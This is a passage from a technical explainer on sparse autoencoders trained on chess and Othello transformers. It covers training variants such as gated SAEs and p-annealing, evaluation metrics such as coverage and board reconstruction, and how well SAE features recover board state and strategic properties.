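The obvious way to train this would be to apply the penalty to the gate's on-or-off output, but that output is a step. A tiny change in g almost never changes it, so training gets no signal about which way to move the weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the positive part of g, and add a third term to the loss:

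loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of ReLU(g)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g))‖²

The third term measures how well the gate's own values would reconstruct the activation, which trains the gate to open for the features needed for reconstruction. These values suffer from shrinkage, but the actual reconstruction doesn't use them. They also pass through a frozen copy of the decoder, so they can't distort the feature directions.

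The gate and the strength share directions, so the encoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Suppose interference produces readings of up to 0.4 along a feature's direction, and the feature produces a reading of 2. An ordinary ReLU can remove the interference only by subtracting 0.4 from every reading, which reduces the 2 to 1.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 also removes the interference but leaves the 2 unchanged.

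In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard ones to reconstruct activations similarly well, though each training step took 50% more computation. Correcting shrinkage accounted for less than half of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard SAE trained on a one-layer language model, froze its directions and corrected only the strengths. This improved the SAE a little, but it still performed much worse than the gated SAE. They concluded that the gated SAE had also learned better directions. Gating could therefore help with Chess-GPT too, even though there is little shrinkage there.

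### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues introduced a different remedy, which leaves the encoder alone and changes the penalty. What researchers want to limit is the number of active features, but a count jumps from one whole number to the next, so training can't reduce it gradually. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute that measures total strength instead. p-annealing moves from the substitute towards the count by raising each strength to a power p:

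penalty = λ(f₁^p + f₂^p + … )

With p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every positive strength raised to the power p approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of active features.

| Feature strengths | Penalty at p = 1 | Penalty at p = 0.2 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 2 × 0.5^0.2 ≈ 1.74 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for one feature at full strength as for two at half strength. When the penalty instead sums activations raised to the power p = 0.2, it is 74% higher for the two features.

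A low power also reduces shrinkage. In the earlier example, where x = 2 and λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty lowered f from 2 to 1.75. If p falls to 0.2 and λ changes so that the penalty on this feature stays about the same, the slope of the penalty is only about a fifth as steep, and the best value of f is about 1.95. The slope becomes extremely steep when f is very small, so weak features tend to vanish while strong ones keep nearly all of their strength.

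Karvonen and colleagues keep the power p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then lower it steadily to 0.2 by the end of training. They start at 1 because it gives a much easier problem. A low power creates many local optima, solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist, and training got stuck in them in their early experiments. If each batch contains 8,192 activations, 300 million tokens make about 36,600 steps, so p falls for nearly three quarters of the run.

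Changing p also changes the size of the penalty. A strength of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the sum at p = 1 but 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.63 at p = 0.2, more than six times as much. With a constant λ, a value suited to the end of training was far too weak at the beginning. Karvonen and colleagues solve this by adjusting λ each time p changes:

new λ = old λ × (sum of f^old p) / (sum of f^new p)

Both sums run over the features in the most recent batches. The new penalty on those batches equals the old one, so lowering p changes the relative penalty on strong and weak features without suddenly changing the total penalty.

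p-annealing works with either kind of encoder, because a gated SAE can use the same power in its own penalty. This gave Karvonen and colleagues four methods to compare: standard and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. Standard SAEs with p-annealing roughly matched gated SAEs without it, and avoided the extra computation.

Other researchers have changed how an SAE selects its features. A TopK SAE doesn't need an L1 penalty, because it keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated position can use more than k features if a simple one uses fewer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, which is meant to control how broad or narrow the features are.

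### The two published sets

Two groups have released SAEs for the chess models described here. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 on Chess-GPT to compare training methods, so their SAEs differ in method, dictionary size and penalty strength. Davis and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer of the UCI chess GPT because they wanted to edit the model's board.

| | Chess-GPT | UCI chess GPT |
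|---|---|---|
| Number of SAEs | over 500 | 12 |
| Layers | after layer 6 of the 8-layer model | each of the 12 layers |
| Method | standard or gated, with or without p-annealing | gated |
| Numbers per activation | 512 | 768 |
| Features | 4,096 or 8,192 | 12,288 |
| Features per dimension | 8 or 16 | 16 |
| Training tokens | 300 million | 1 billion |

Karvonen and colleagues chose layer 6 because linear probes decode the board state accurately there. They varied the starting value of λ from 0.02 to 2. Training one SAE takes much less than a day on a single GPU, so training hundreds is practical.

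Davis and colleagues compared dictionaries with 2, 4, 8 and 16 features per dimension. The smaller ones ran out of capacity even at early layers, used more features at once and gave noticeably worse reconstructions. The largest left many features unused at the early layers but did better at the deeper ones. A dictionary of 12,288 features has sixteen times as many features as there are piece-on-square facts, which is more than enough for one feature per fact, but the loss doesn't require the SAE to assign them that way.

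The choice of token affects what a feature appears to mean. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features typically depend on whose turn it is, as do the labels of a successful linear probe. One feature was active for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was. The researchers suggest it represents an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row. If the board were labelled by white and black, this feature would look like a mixture of two unrelated facts.

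Karvonen and colleagues analyse activations only from the full stops before White's moves, so that "my knight" always means a white knight. This also excludes positions partway through a move and characters where probes recover little information about the board. But it leaves out every position in which Black is to move. The UCI chess GPT's input has no full stops, and Davis and colleagues trained their SAEs on the stream of square tokens instead.

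### L0 and loss recovered

L0 is one of the two numbers researchers usually use to judge a trained SAE without labels. It measures sparsity as the average number of active features per input, so a feature with a strength of 0.01 counts the same as one with a strength of 10. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active features, which raise L0 while adding little to the reconstruction.

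Loss recovered measures how well the chess model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. It compares three values of the model's next-token loss:

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_original)

H_original is the normal loss, H_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_zero is the loss when every number in the activation is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0. This is a better test than reconstruction error alone, because a small error could remove information that the model's predictions depend on, while a large one could change only numbers that don't affect them.

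For the SAEs on the UCI chess GPT, Davis and colleagues report an average L0 of 14.35 and an average loss score of 0.95, which appears to be the same measure. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and a typical middlegame still has more than 14, so these SAEs can't be using one active feature for each piece. Some features may cover several pieces, and the fixed starting point b_d may account for pieces that rarely leave their original squares. The SAEs may also leave some pieces out.

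The score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because the zero point of the scale is a model that does worse than random guessing. On average, the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.25, from 0.94 to 1.19, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 22% (e^−0.25 ≈ 0.78). For the score to be 0.95, H_zero must be about 0.94 + 0.25/0.05 ≈ 5.9, while guessing at random among the 72 tokens would give a loss of ln 72 ≈ 4.3. Even a mediocre reconstruction will therefore score far above zero. The results varied by layer, with increases in loss from 0.09 to 0.55.

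Perfect scores for L0 and loss recovered would not show that the features mean anything. If a dictionary had one feature for every position in the data, L0 would be 1 and loss recovered would be 100%, because a single feature would reproduce each activation. But the SAE would have revealed nothing about knights, pawns or pins. A dictionary of a few thousand features can't have one for every possible chess position, but it could have one for each of many positions in common openings.

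Trained SAEs can also score well on L0 and loss recovered without having more meaningful features. Gated SAEs had a clear advantage on both measures, but when Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked people to rate features without knowing which SAE they came from, the gated SAEs' features were not clearly more interpretable (p = 0.06). Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In Chess-GPT, Karvonen and colleagues found that many features reflected only surface properties of the text, such as the presence of a particular character. Such features can help rebuild an activation and predict the next token without representing anything on the board. Karvonen and colleagues also found that dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on L0 and loss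 recovered, and differed only when they compared the features with the actual board.

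## How can one tell what a feature stands for?

The features of a trained SAE are unlabeled, so a researcher has to work out whether each one represents a knight on f3, a pinned piece or just the letter "N" in the text. In chess, a program can test any interpretation against the true position.

### Reading the strongest examples

The usual method is to collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Karvonen and colleagues did this for a few features of Chess-GPT and concluded, for example, that one feature detects positions where the player to move can capture en passant, a pawn capture that is legal for only one turn. They describe these interpretations as subjective and argue that manual inspection in general depends on the researcher's knowledge and tends to give inconsistent results.

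The positions that activate a feature most strongly are a small and unusual sample. Suppose the top twenty positions for a feature all contain a pin. The feature might still be weakly active in hundreds of positions without one, and inactive in most positions that have one. A researcher who read only the top twenty would not notice the low precision or the low recall.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network receives the board directly, with one token per square. They split the network's computation into sparse features using variants of the SAE that approximate a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. As a check, three chess players rated how consistent each feature's activations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the MLP layers averaged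 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

For a selection of features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule specifying the squares on which the feature should be active. They then measured the rule's precision and recall on up to 1,000 activations per feature. These are five of their interpretations:

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
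| Opponent's piece that my pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The queens can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that will cost me a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square of the same colour as my king's | 100% | 8.6% |

The perfect score for the knight is unsurprising, because the network's input already contains the pieces. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some other features to feature splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of a broader concept. The feature for squares of the king's colour is active only on squares of that colour, but on fewer than one in ten of them, so it probably represents something narrower. High precision alone therefore can't show whether a feature has the proposed meaning or a more specific one.

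### A catalogue of facts about the board

Karvonen and colleagues instead started with a list of facts about the board, then had a program search each dictionary for matching features. They call each fact a board state property (BSP) and define it formally as a function g that takes a position and returns 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. The search requires no human judgement and takes less than five minutes per SAE.

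The BSPs fall into two groups. The first contains the 768 facts about which piece is on which square, such as "my knight is on f3". The second contains 140 facts that matter for strategy or for finding legal moves. Karvonen and colleagues chose these based on their knowledge of chess and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero.

| Strategic BSP | Number | True if |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | the player to move is in check |
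| Can check | 1 | that player can give check with the next move |
| Queen | 1 | that player still has a queen |
| Can capture queen | 1 | that player can take the opponent's queen |
| Bishop pair | 1 | that player still has both bishops |
| Castling rights | 3 | that player may still castle (at all, on the king's side, on the queen's side) |
| Fork | 1 | that player attacks several major pieces at once |
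| Pin | 1 | a piece cannot move without exposing its king |
| En passant | 1 | that player can capture en passant |
| Ambiguous moves | 1 | two pieces of the same type can reach the same square |
| Threatened squares | 64 | the opponent threatens the given square |
| Legal moves | 64 | that player can legally move to the given square |

Some of these facts depend on more than where the pieces stand. White can no longer castle if the king has left e1 and come back, and en passant is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. The "board" in the definition of a BSP therefore has to include the small amount of history that any chess program keeps.

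The piece-on-square facts together determine the arrangement of pieces, so a score over all of them measures how much of the board state an SAE has recovered. The strategic facts follow from the position, and Chess-GPT may or may not compute them.

### Coverage

A BSP is either true or false, but a feature has a strength, so the comparison needs a cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues count feature f as "on" for an activation x if its strength exceeds a fraction t of its maximum:

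on(x) = 1 if f(x) > t × f_max, otherwise 0

Here f_max is the highest strength the feature reaches in the data. If f_max is 10 and t is 0.2, the feature is on whenever its strength is above 2. Because the threshold is a fraction of the maximum, the same t can be used for features with very different strengths. A higher t excludes weak activations, which can raise precision but never recall. Karvonen and colleagues try every t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best value is typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

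Each feature is now a yes-or-no detector, so it has an F1 score for every BSP. Coverage takes the best feature for each BSP and averages the results:

coverage = (1 / number of BSPs) × sum over BSPs g of [highest F1 of any feature for g]

Descriptions of this score differ on the threshold t. In the formula published by Karvonen and colleagues, each BSP uses its own best t. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which applies the same evaluation suite to Othello-GPT, describes a single t shared by all BSPs. A shared threshold can only give an equal or lower score.

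For example, suppose that my knight is on f3 in 200 out of 1,000 positions, and that features A and B are active in different positions:

| | Times on | Times right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Feature B | 90 | 88 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| A or B | 190 | 186 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

This could happen if A detected the knight together with a pawn on e4, and B detected it together with a pawn on d4. Between them, A and B detect the knight almost every time, but coverage uses only the best single feature, so this BSP contributes 0.65 to the average. An SAE therefore gets higher coverage if it has one feature per fact, and Karvonen and colleagues present coverage as a measure of how far each feature has a single meaning.

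A coverage score well above zero can still be meaningless. If a fact is true in a share p of positions, a feature that is always on has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives 0.33 for the knight in the example, and 0.52 for a fact that is true in 35% of positions. To check how much such effects raised their scores, Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Chess-GPT with random weights. For "can check", the best feature scored 0.54 on the trained model and 0.52 on the random one, so the 0.54 is hardly evidence of a feature for checks.

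### Board reconstruction

The other score measures what the features reveal together. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find every BSP that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95. A feature can meet this threshold for several BSPs. For example, a feature that is active only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 meets it for both pieces, even if that combination is rare.

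They then rebuild the board in 1,000 other games with a simple rule:

prediction for g = 1 if any feature that passed the test for g is on, otherwise 0

In the knight example, A and B both pass, so the rule finds the knight in 186 of the 200 positions. No single feature needs high recall, because other features can cover the cases it misses. Cao and colleagues also specify that a feature must reach the required precision on at least ten positions. Without this minimum, a feature that was on only once, and right by luck, would have perfect precision.

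The required precision is high because a single active feature is enough to place a piece on the board. Suppose ten features for the knight are each on in 100 positions. All ten are correct in the same 95, but each is wrong in a different five. Each has a precision of 0.95, but together they are on in 145 positions and correct in 95, so their combined precision is only 0.66. The rule also allows more than one piece per square, so the features can place both a knight and a bishop on f3, whereas a linear probe assigns that square one of thirteen options.

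The 0.95 in the table is the F1 for a single fact across many positions. To get the reconstruction score, Karvonen and colleagues instead calculate one F1 for all the pieces on each board, then average over all the test boards. On a board where 12 pieces count towards the score, if the features place 10, 9 of them correctly, then precision is 0.9, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. A board on which no feature places a piece scores zero.

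Cao and colleagues instead describe pooling the squares from all boards and calculating a single F1, which gives more weight to boards with many pieces to find. Suppose the features find 18 out of 20 pieces on one board and 1 out of 4 on another, with no false alarms. The boards' F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.40, which average to 0.67, but pooling gives 0.88. Published reconstruction scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of average.

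Reconstruction is higher than coverage when several precise features each cover some of the positions where a fact holds, as A and B do. Coverage can be higher for facts such as "can check", where the best feature is mediocre and few features reach a precision of 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues stress that a different rule for recovering the board might produce qualitatively different results. For example, a rule that weighed features against one another could use features with a precision of 0.9, which their rule discards.

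### Why unmoved pieces don't count

Neither score counts empty squares or pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so anyone who knows the move number can guess most of the board. A feature that detects only the full stop after the number 2 would have a precision above 0.95 for White's king on e1, the rook on a1 and many other pieces, even though it contains no information about the moves.

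Karvonen and colleagues showed that an SAE's board reconstruction score can come mostly from the token's place in the text. They trained an SAE on activations after Chess-GPT's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares but only 0.01 when they left those pieces out.

Because of this safeguard, a rook that stays on a1 for thirty moves never counts towards the score, although it affects which moves are legal. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the features represent the complete board.

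Excluding squares can also distort an average. Cao and colleagues report that, in Othello, the evaluation suite still divides by all 192 combinations of square and content, although the 64 combinations for empty squares now always score zero. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 128/192 ≈ 0.67. Cao and colleagues left their results uncorrected to keep them comparable with earlier ones.

Leaving out starting squares does not prevent misleading scores for the strategic BSPs. The right to castle becomes less common as the game goes on, and castling appears in the text as "0-0", so a detector can score well without tracking the board. A linear probe on the random copy of Chess-GPT reached an F1 of 0.89 for castling rights. For these properties, comparison with a random model is the main protection against a misleading score.

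### The researchers' preconceptions

The main objection to both scores is that the researchers wrote the catalogue. SAEs are appealing because they can find concepts that nobody has labelled, but a feature for a concept outside the catalogue raises neither score, even if Chess-GPT relies on it. The feature in Leela Chess Zero for squares of the king's colour, for example, corresponds to nothing in the catalogue. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and that the catalogue may leave out important strategic concepts.

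A low score is also hard to interpret. If Chess-GPT represents common formations instead of single pieces, an SAE that described it faithfully would have low coverage. Chess-GPT may also not represent some strategic facts at all. Even a linear probe reached an F1 of only 0.67 for pins, and Karvonen and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to determine whether the model represents such facts.

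They reply that the metrics are still a useful signal of an SAE's quality. SAEs trained on a random network scored far lower on both metrics for piece-on-square facts. Larger dictionaries scored better on both metrics, but not on L0 or loss recovered. The SAEs with the highest scores reconstructed activations well with few active features, and their features also made the most sense on manual inspection.

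Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT. All had similar sparsity, with an average of 184 to 260 active features (L0), but their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Measuring L0 could not have revealed this difference.

This is good evidence that the scores can rank SAEs trained on the same model. It doesn't justify treating a coverage of 0.5 as half of what Chess-GPT knows, because coverage is measured against a list that people wrote. High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. The SAE isn't trained on the list, so if its features match the list much better than features from a random network do, Chess-GPT's activations must contain much of the same structure.

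### Later versions of the idea

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that receives a board and predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They chose the SAE whose best features most closely matched a catalogue of 93 labelled concepts, rather than relying on reconstruction error alone. Of these concepts, 64 were piece locations and 29 were facts such as checks, open files and possible captures. They later used the SAE's features to change Maia-2's moves.

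Jiao and colleagues scored each match by ROC-AUC instead of F1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a feature is stronger in a random position where the concept is present than in a random position where it is absent, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common the concept is, but it can hide false alarms. If a concept is present in 10 out of 1,000 positions, and a feature is equally active in those 10 and in 50 others, its ROC-AUC is about 0.97, although five out of six activations are false alarms and its F1 is only 0.29. A high ROC-AUC for Maia-2 is therefore a weaker result than an equally high coverage for Chess-GPT.

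With this method, the labels affect which SAE the researchers use but are not part of the training loss. Jiao and colleagues kept the 93 concepts separate from the 172 they used in their main experiments. For each of those 172 concepts, they ranked the features by ROC-AUC and kept the top 100.

Researchers who study general language models have no known board to check features against, so they use a wider range of tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench* with eight metrics, including how well the features separate different concepts and whether they can be used to remove specific knowledge from a model. Improvements on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were slightly worse than others on the proxies but much better at separating concepts.

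## How much of the board do the features recover?

### Features for pieces, threats and special moves

Some of the features that Karvonen and colleagues found in Chess-GPT correspond to one fact about one square, such as a knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move. Another feature covers two mirrored squares, detecting an opponent's knight on e2 or e7 depending on whose turn it is. Other features represent a relation between pieces anywhere on the board. One detects a rook that threatens a queen, and another detects a move that blocks a diagonal check with a piece that is then pinned.

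The feature for en passant is hard to explain as a response to the text alone. In an example game from Karvonen's team, White plays "c4" on move 23, putting a pawn next to a black pawn on b4. Black may capture en passant only if the white pawn came from c2, but the text would also be "c4" if it had come from c3. To detect that the capture is available, the network needs the positions of both pawns before the move.

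Many features indicate several pieces at once. When feature 172 of one chess SAE is active, there is a 98% chance that White has a knight on f3 and a 79% chance that Black has a bishop on g4, a common way of pinning that knight against White's queen. When the feature is above half its maximum strength, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. With a low threshold, the feature therefore meets the 95% precision requirement only for the knight. With a 50% threshold, it meets it for both pieces, but it counts as active in fewer positions and so detects the knight less often. This trade-off may explain why the best threshold is usually 20% or lower.

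We can't infer from these examples how common board features are. Kutasov and Steinberg examined a chess SAE with 4,096 features over 100 games. They sorted the characters of the game text into seven categories, such as full stops, column letters and piece letters, and recorded where each feature exceeded 20% of its maximum strength. Almost half of the features were tied to a single category. Some of these may only mark a place in the notation, but others combine a place with a fact about the board, such as a full stop when White is in check.

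### The overall scores

Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs on the 768 piece-on-square facts in chess and the 128 in Othello. As a control, they trained SAEs on copies of both models with random weights. The table gives the best SAE score and the score of a linear probe at the same layer.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
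| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

F1 combines precision and recall, so a score of 0.85 is not enough to work out how many pieces the features miss and how many they place wrongly. If the features' combined precision is P, their recall is F1 × P / (2P − F1). With a precision of 0.95, a score of 0.85 would mean that the features find about 77% of the pieces that have left their starting squares, or roughly nine out of twelve. If false alarms from different features add up, precision is below 0.95, and recall must be above 77% to give the same score.

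Coverage is much lower than reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the many features that detect configurations instead of single pieces. The features also detect some facts about the board much better than others. Their slides for a talk on this work list a best F1 of 0.99 for a white pawn on b6, 0.83 for one on b7 and only 0.23 for a black queen on h7. However, the slides give an average of 0.63 instead of 0.48, so these numbers may only illustrate how coverage works.

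Having thousands of features is not enough for an SAE to score well. In the control, which uses a copy of Chess-GPT with random weights, the features recover almost none of the board. A linear probe does a little better, with an F1 of 0.26, so the random model's activations contain some information about pieces that have moved, but hardly any feature captures it with 95% precision.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. One likely reason is that a random network still responds differently to different texts, so an SAE can find regular patterns in its activations. But a random network has not learned to work out a chess position, so its SAE features recover the board poorly.

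Single neurons in the layer 6 MLP also reconstruct both boards surprisingly well under the same scoring rule, though not as well as SAE features do. Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT must therefore already keep some facts about the board partly separate without the SAE.

Reconstruction is higher in Othello (0.95) than in chess (0.85). This may be because Othello is simpler, with only two kinds of disc. Chess-GPT also has to combine several characters into one move, whereas Othello-GPT receives each move as a single token.

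The coverage scores may be slightly too low in chess and considerably too low in Othello. Cao and colleagues found that the Othello evaluation divides by 192 facts even though only 128 of them can count toward the score. If this applies to the score of 0.52, the average over the 128 facts is 0.78. In chess, 48 of the 768 facts can never count, because pawns can't stand on the first or last row (32 facts) and a pawn on its own side's starting row has never moved (16 facts). Leaving these out would raise the chess score from 0.48 to 0.51 at most. This flaw can't have affected the linear probes, because it would have made their scores of 0.98 and 0.99 impossible.

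### Conflicting figures for chess

The appendix to the same paper gives lower scores for the chess pieces. The best SAE there has a coverage of 0.41 and a reconstruction score of 0.67, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 in the main table. Both pairs are labeled as the best that any SAE achieved at layer 6, and it is unclear why they differ.

The higher figures seem unlikely to come from counting pieces on their starting squares. Counting them would probably have raised the random model's scores too, as it did for the SAE at layer 1, but those scores are 0.11 and 0.01 in both tables. The linear probe's F1 is also 0.98 in both. Only the figures for SAEs on the trained model differ. The two tables might use different sets of SAEs or select the threshold differently.

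With a precision of 0.95, a reconstruction score of 0.67 would mean that the features find about 52% of the moved pieces instead of 77%. The gap to the linear probe would be 0.31 instead of 0.13. In either case, the features recover far more of the board than a random model's features and clearly less than a probe, but a more exact claim about chess depends on which table is right.

### An earlier failure in Othello

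An earlier experiment suggested that SAEs miss nearly all of the board. It used an Othello model of the same size as Othello-GPT but trained on only 640,000 games, and an SAE with 1,024 features at layer 6. Linear probes detected 180 of the 192 facts about the contents of a square with a ROC-AUC above 0.9. The other 12 concerned the four central squares, which are full from the start. Only 9 of those 180 facts could be detected that well by a single SAE feature.

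All nine features detected whether a square was empty. This is easy to compute in Othello, because a square is full if its token has appeared earlier in the game. The best feature for a disc's owner reached 0.86, but it was for a corner, where discs never change colour. The best for any other square reached 0.83. So the SAE had found hardly anything that required the network to track captures.

The standard for success was stricter than board reconstruction. A single feature had to separate the positions where a fact was true from those where it was false, so a feature for a group of discs would usually fail. For example, one feature was active when all the squares from F2 to F6 held white discs, and partly active when E2 to E6 did. It would fail as a detector of any one of those discs because it is inactive when the rest of the line is missing, but it could help to place all five under the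 rule that Karvonen and colleagues later used.

Coverage is also based on one feature per fact, but it averages the F1 scores instead of counting how many facts pass a threshold. An SAE whose best features all scored 0.5 would have a coverage of 0.5, even if none of them passed the threshold. Because both board scores leave out empty squares, none of the nine successful features would have contributed to either.

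The quality of the SAE and of the Othello model probably also mattered. The SAE used the same weights for its encoder and decoder and was trained on about 5 million different activations, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million. About 5% of the Othello model's predictions were illegal, compared with 0.01% for Othello-GPT. Using separate encoder and decoder weights and moving to earlier layers raised the number of detected facts from 9 to 33, still less than a fifth of the total. Another group trained SAEs on the original Othello-GPT at layer 6 and reported results very similar to the first ones, so the weaker Othello model cannot be the main reason for the failure.

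The figures of 9 out of 180 and 0.95 are therefore compatible. Few features of SAEs trained on Othello models represent the contents of a single square, but together the features can determine most of the board.

### Strategic properties

Karvonen and colleagues also scored their SAEs on the strategic facts in their catalogue. The last column of the table below applies Garg's idea of measuring a score against a floor. It treats the random model's reconstruction score as the floor and the linear probe's F1 as the ceiling, and gives the share of the distance between them that the trained model's features cover:

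share = (reconstruction, trained − reconstruction, random) / (probe − reconstruction, random)

| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction, trained | Coverage, trained | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, random | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 100% |
| En passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Can capture queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 94% |
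| Castling rights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 92% |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 87% |
| Legal moves | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Bishop pair | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 35% |
| Ambiguous moves | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 35% |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 30% |
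| Can check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 19% |

Some of the highest scores mean very little. The random model's features reconstruct "has a queen" with an F1 of 0.95, so the trained model's 0.97 is only slightly better. Players usually keep their queens for a good part of the game, so a feature active only at early move numbers can predict a queen with high precision. Even a feature that was always on would match the random model's coverage of 0.93 if the player to move had a queen in 87% of positions. The scores for the bishop pair are inflated in the same way.

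For castling rights, the random model's features score 0.75 and the trained model's score 0.98, which closes most of the gap between the random model and the probe. Surface patterns can explain much of the trained model's score, but not all of it. The same is true of threatened squares, where the random model's features score 0.73, probably because some squares are threatened in nearly every game, such as those diagonally in front of the opponent's unmoved pawns.

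En passant gives cleaner evidence because the notation doesn't mark when the capture is available. The random model's features never detect this reliably, while the trained model's features score 0.92. A single feature reaches 0.90, so the SAE has isolated this rule of chess almost exactly.

The features do much worse on forks and pins. If their combined precision is 0.95, reconstruction scores of 0.20 for pins and 0.13 for forks mean that they detect about one pin in nine and one fork in fourteen. The low figure for pins is consistent with the precise pin feature described above, since blocking a diagonal check creates only one of many kinds of pin. Pins also have a coverage of 0.25 on the random model, so most of the trained model's 0.33 could come from a feature that is active too often.

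Linear probes also score below 0.7 for forks and pins, which limits what we can conclude about the SAE. The probe's F1 is below 0.95 for six strategic properties, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Chess-GPT does not represent these linearly. If so, an SAE has no clean direction to find. For "can capture queen", the features score 0.62 and the probe only 0.66, which fits this explanation. The features seem to recover nearly all the information that is linearly available.

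For "can check", by contrast, the probe scores 0.93, so the activations contain most of the information, but the features recover little of it. For legal moves, the probe scores 0.92 and the features 0.66. This gap is more surprising than the one for pins, because the network has to predict a legal move. One difficulty is that a square can be a legal destination for many reasons (a rook might reach it along a row, or a pawn by capturing), and each reason might have its own feature, or none.

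### The perfect score for check

Check is the only property with a score of 1.00 on every measure, and the random model's features fail to detect it. However, a network could get a perfect score without using the position of any piece, by remembering the plus sign that PGN uses to mark every check. In "Nd4+ 26.", the sign comes four characters before the full stop where Karvonen and colleagues read the activations.

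Kutasov and Steinberg tested 30 features that had counted as perfect detectors of check. They removed the plus sign from the text and left the moves unchanged, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26." White was still in check, but the 30 features were almost never active. Chess-GPT's probability of making a legal move also fell, from about 100% to about 60%, which means it often ignored the check.

Chess-GPT can nevertheless detect a check from the position. When Kutasov and Steinberg stopped the text just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time. After they removed the sign, it still made legal moves more often than they would have expected from a model with no information about the check. So Chess-GPT seems to have some information about checks that these 30 features do not capture.

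Removing the plus sign also makes the text misleading, because in Chess-GPT's training games a move without one never gives check. The network may treat the missing sign as strong evidence against a check, even if it would otherwise have detected one from the pieces. That the features do not activate shows that they depend on the sign, but they may also respond to other evidence of a check.

Several of the 30 features distinguish between kinds of check. Two indicate a check from a rook or queen above the king, one a check from a rook or queen to the side, and one a check from a bishop or queen to the upper left. The text doesn't include the direction of an attack or the king's current square, so these features must combine the check sign with information about the position. Another detects a knight check, which might be easier to read from the text because the knight's letter appears in the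 move. Nearly all the interpretations had exceptions, and Kutasov and Steinberg warn that their project took only five days and could contain bugs.

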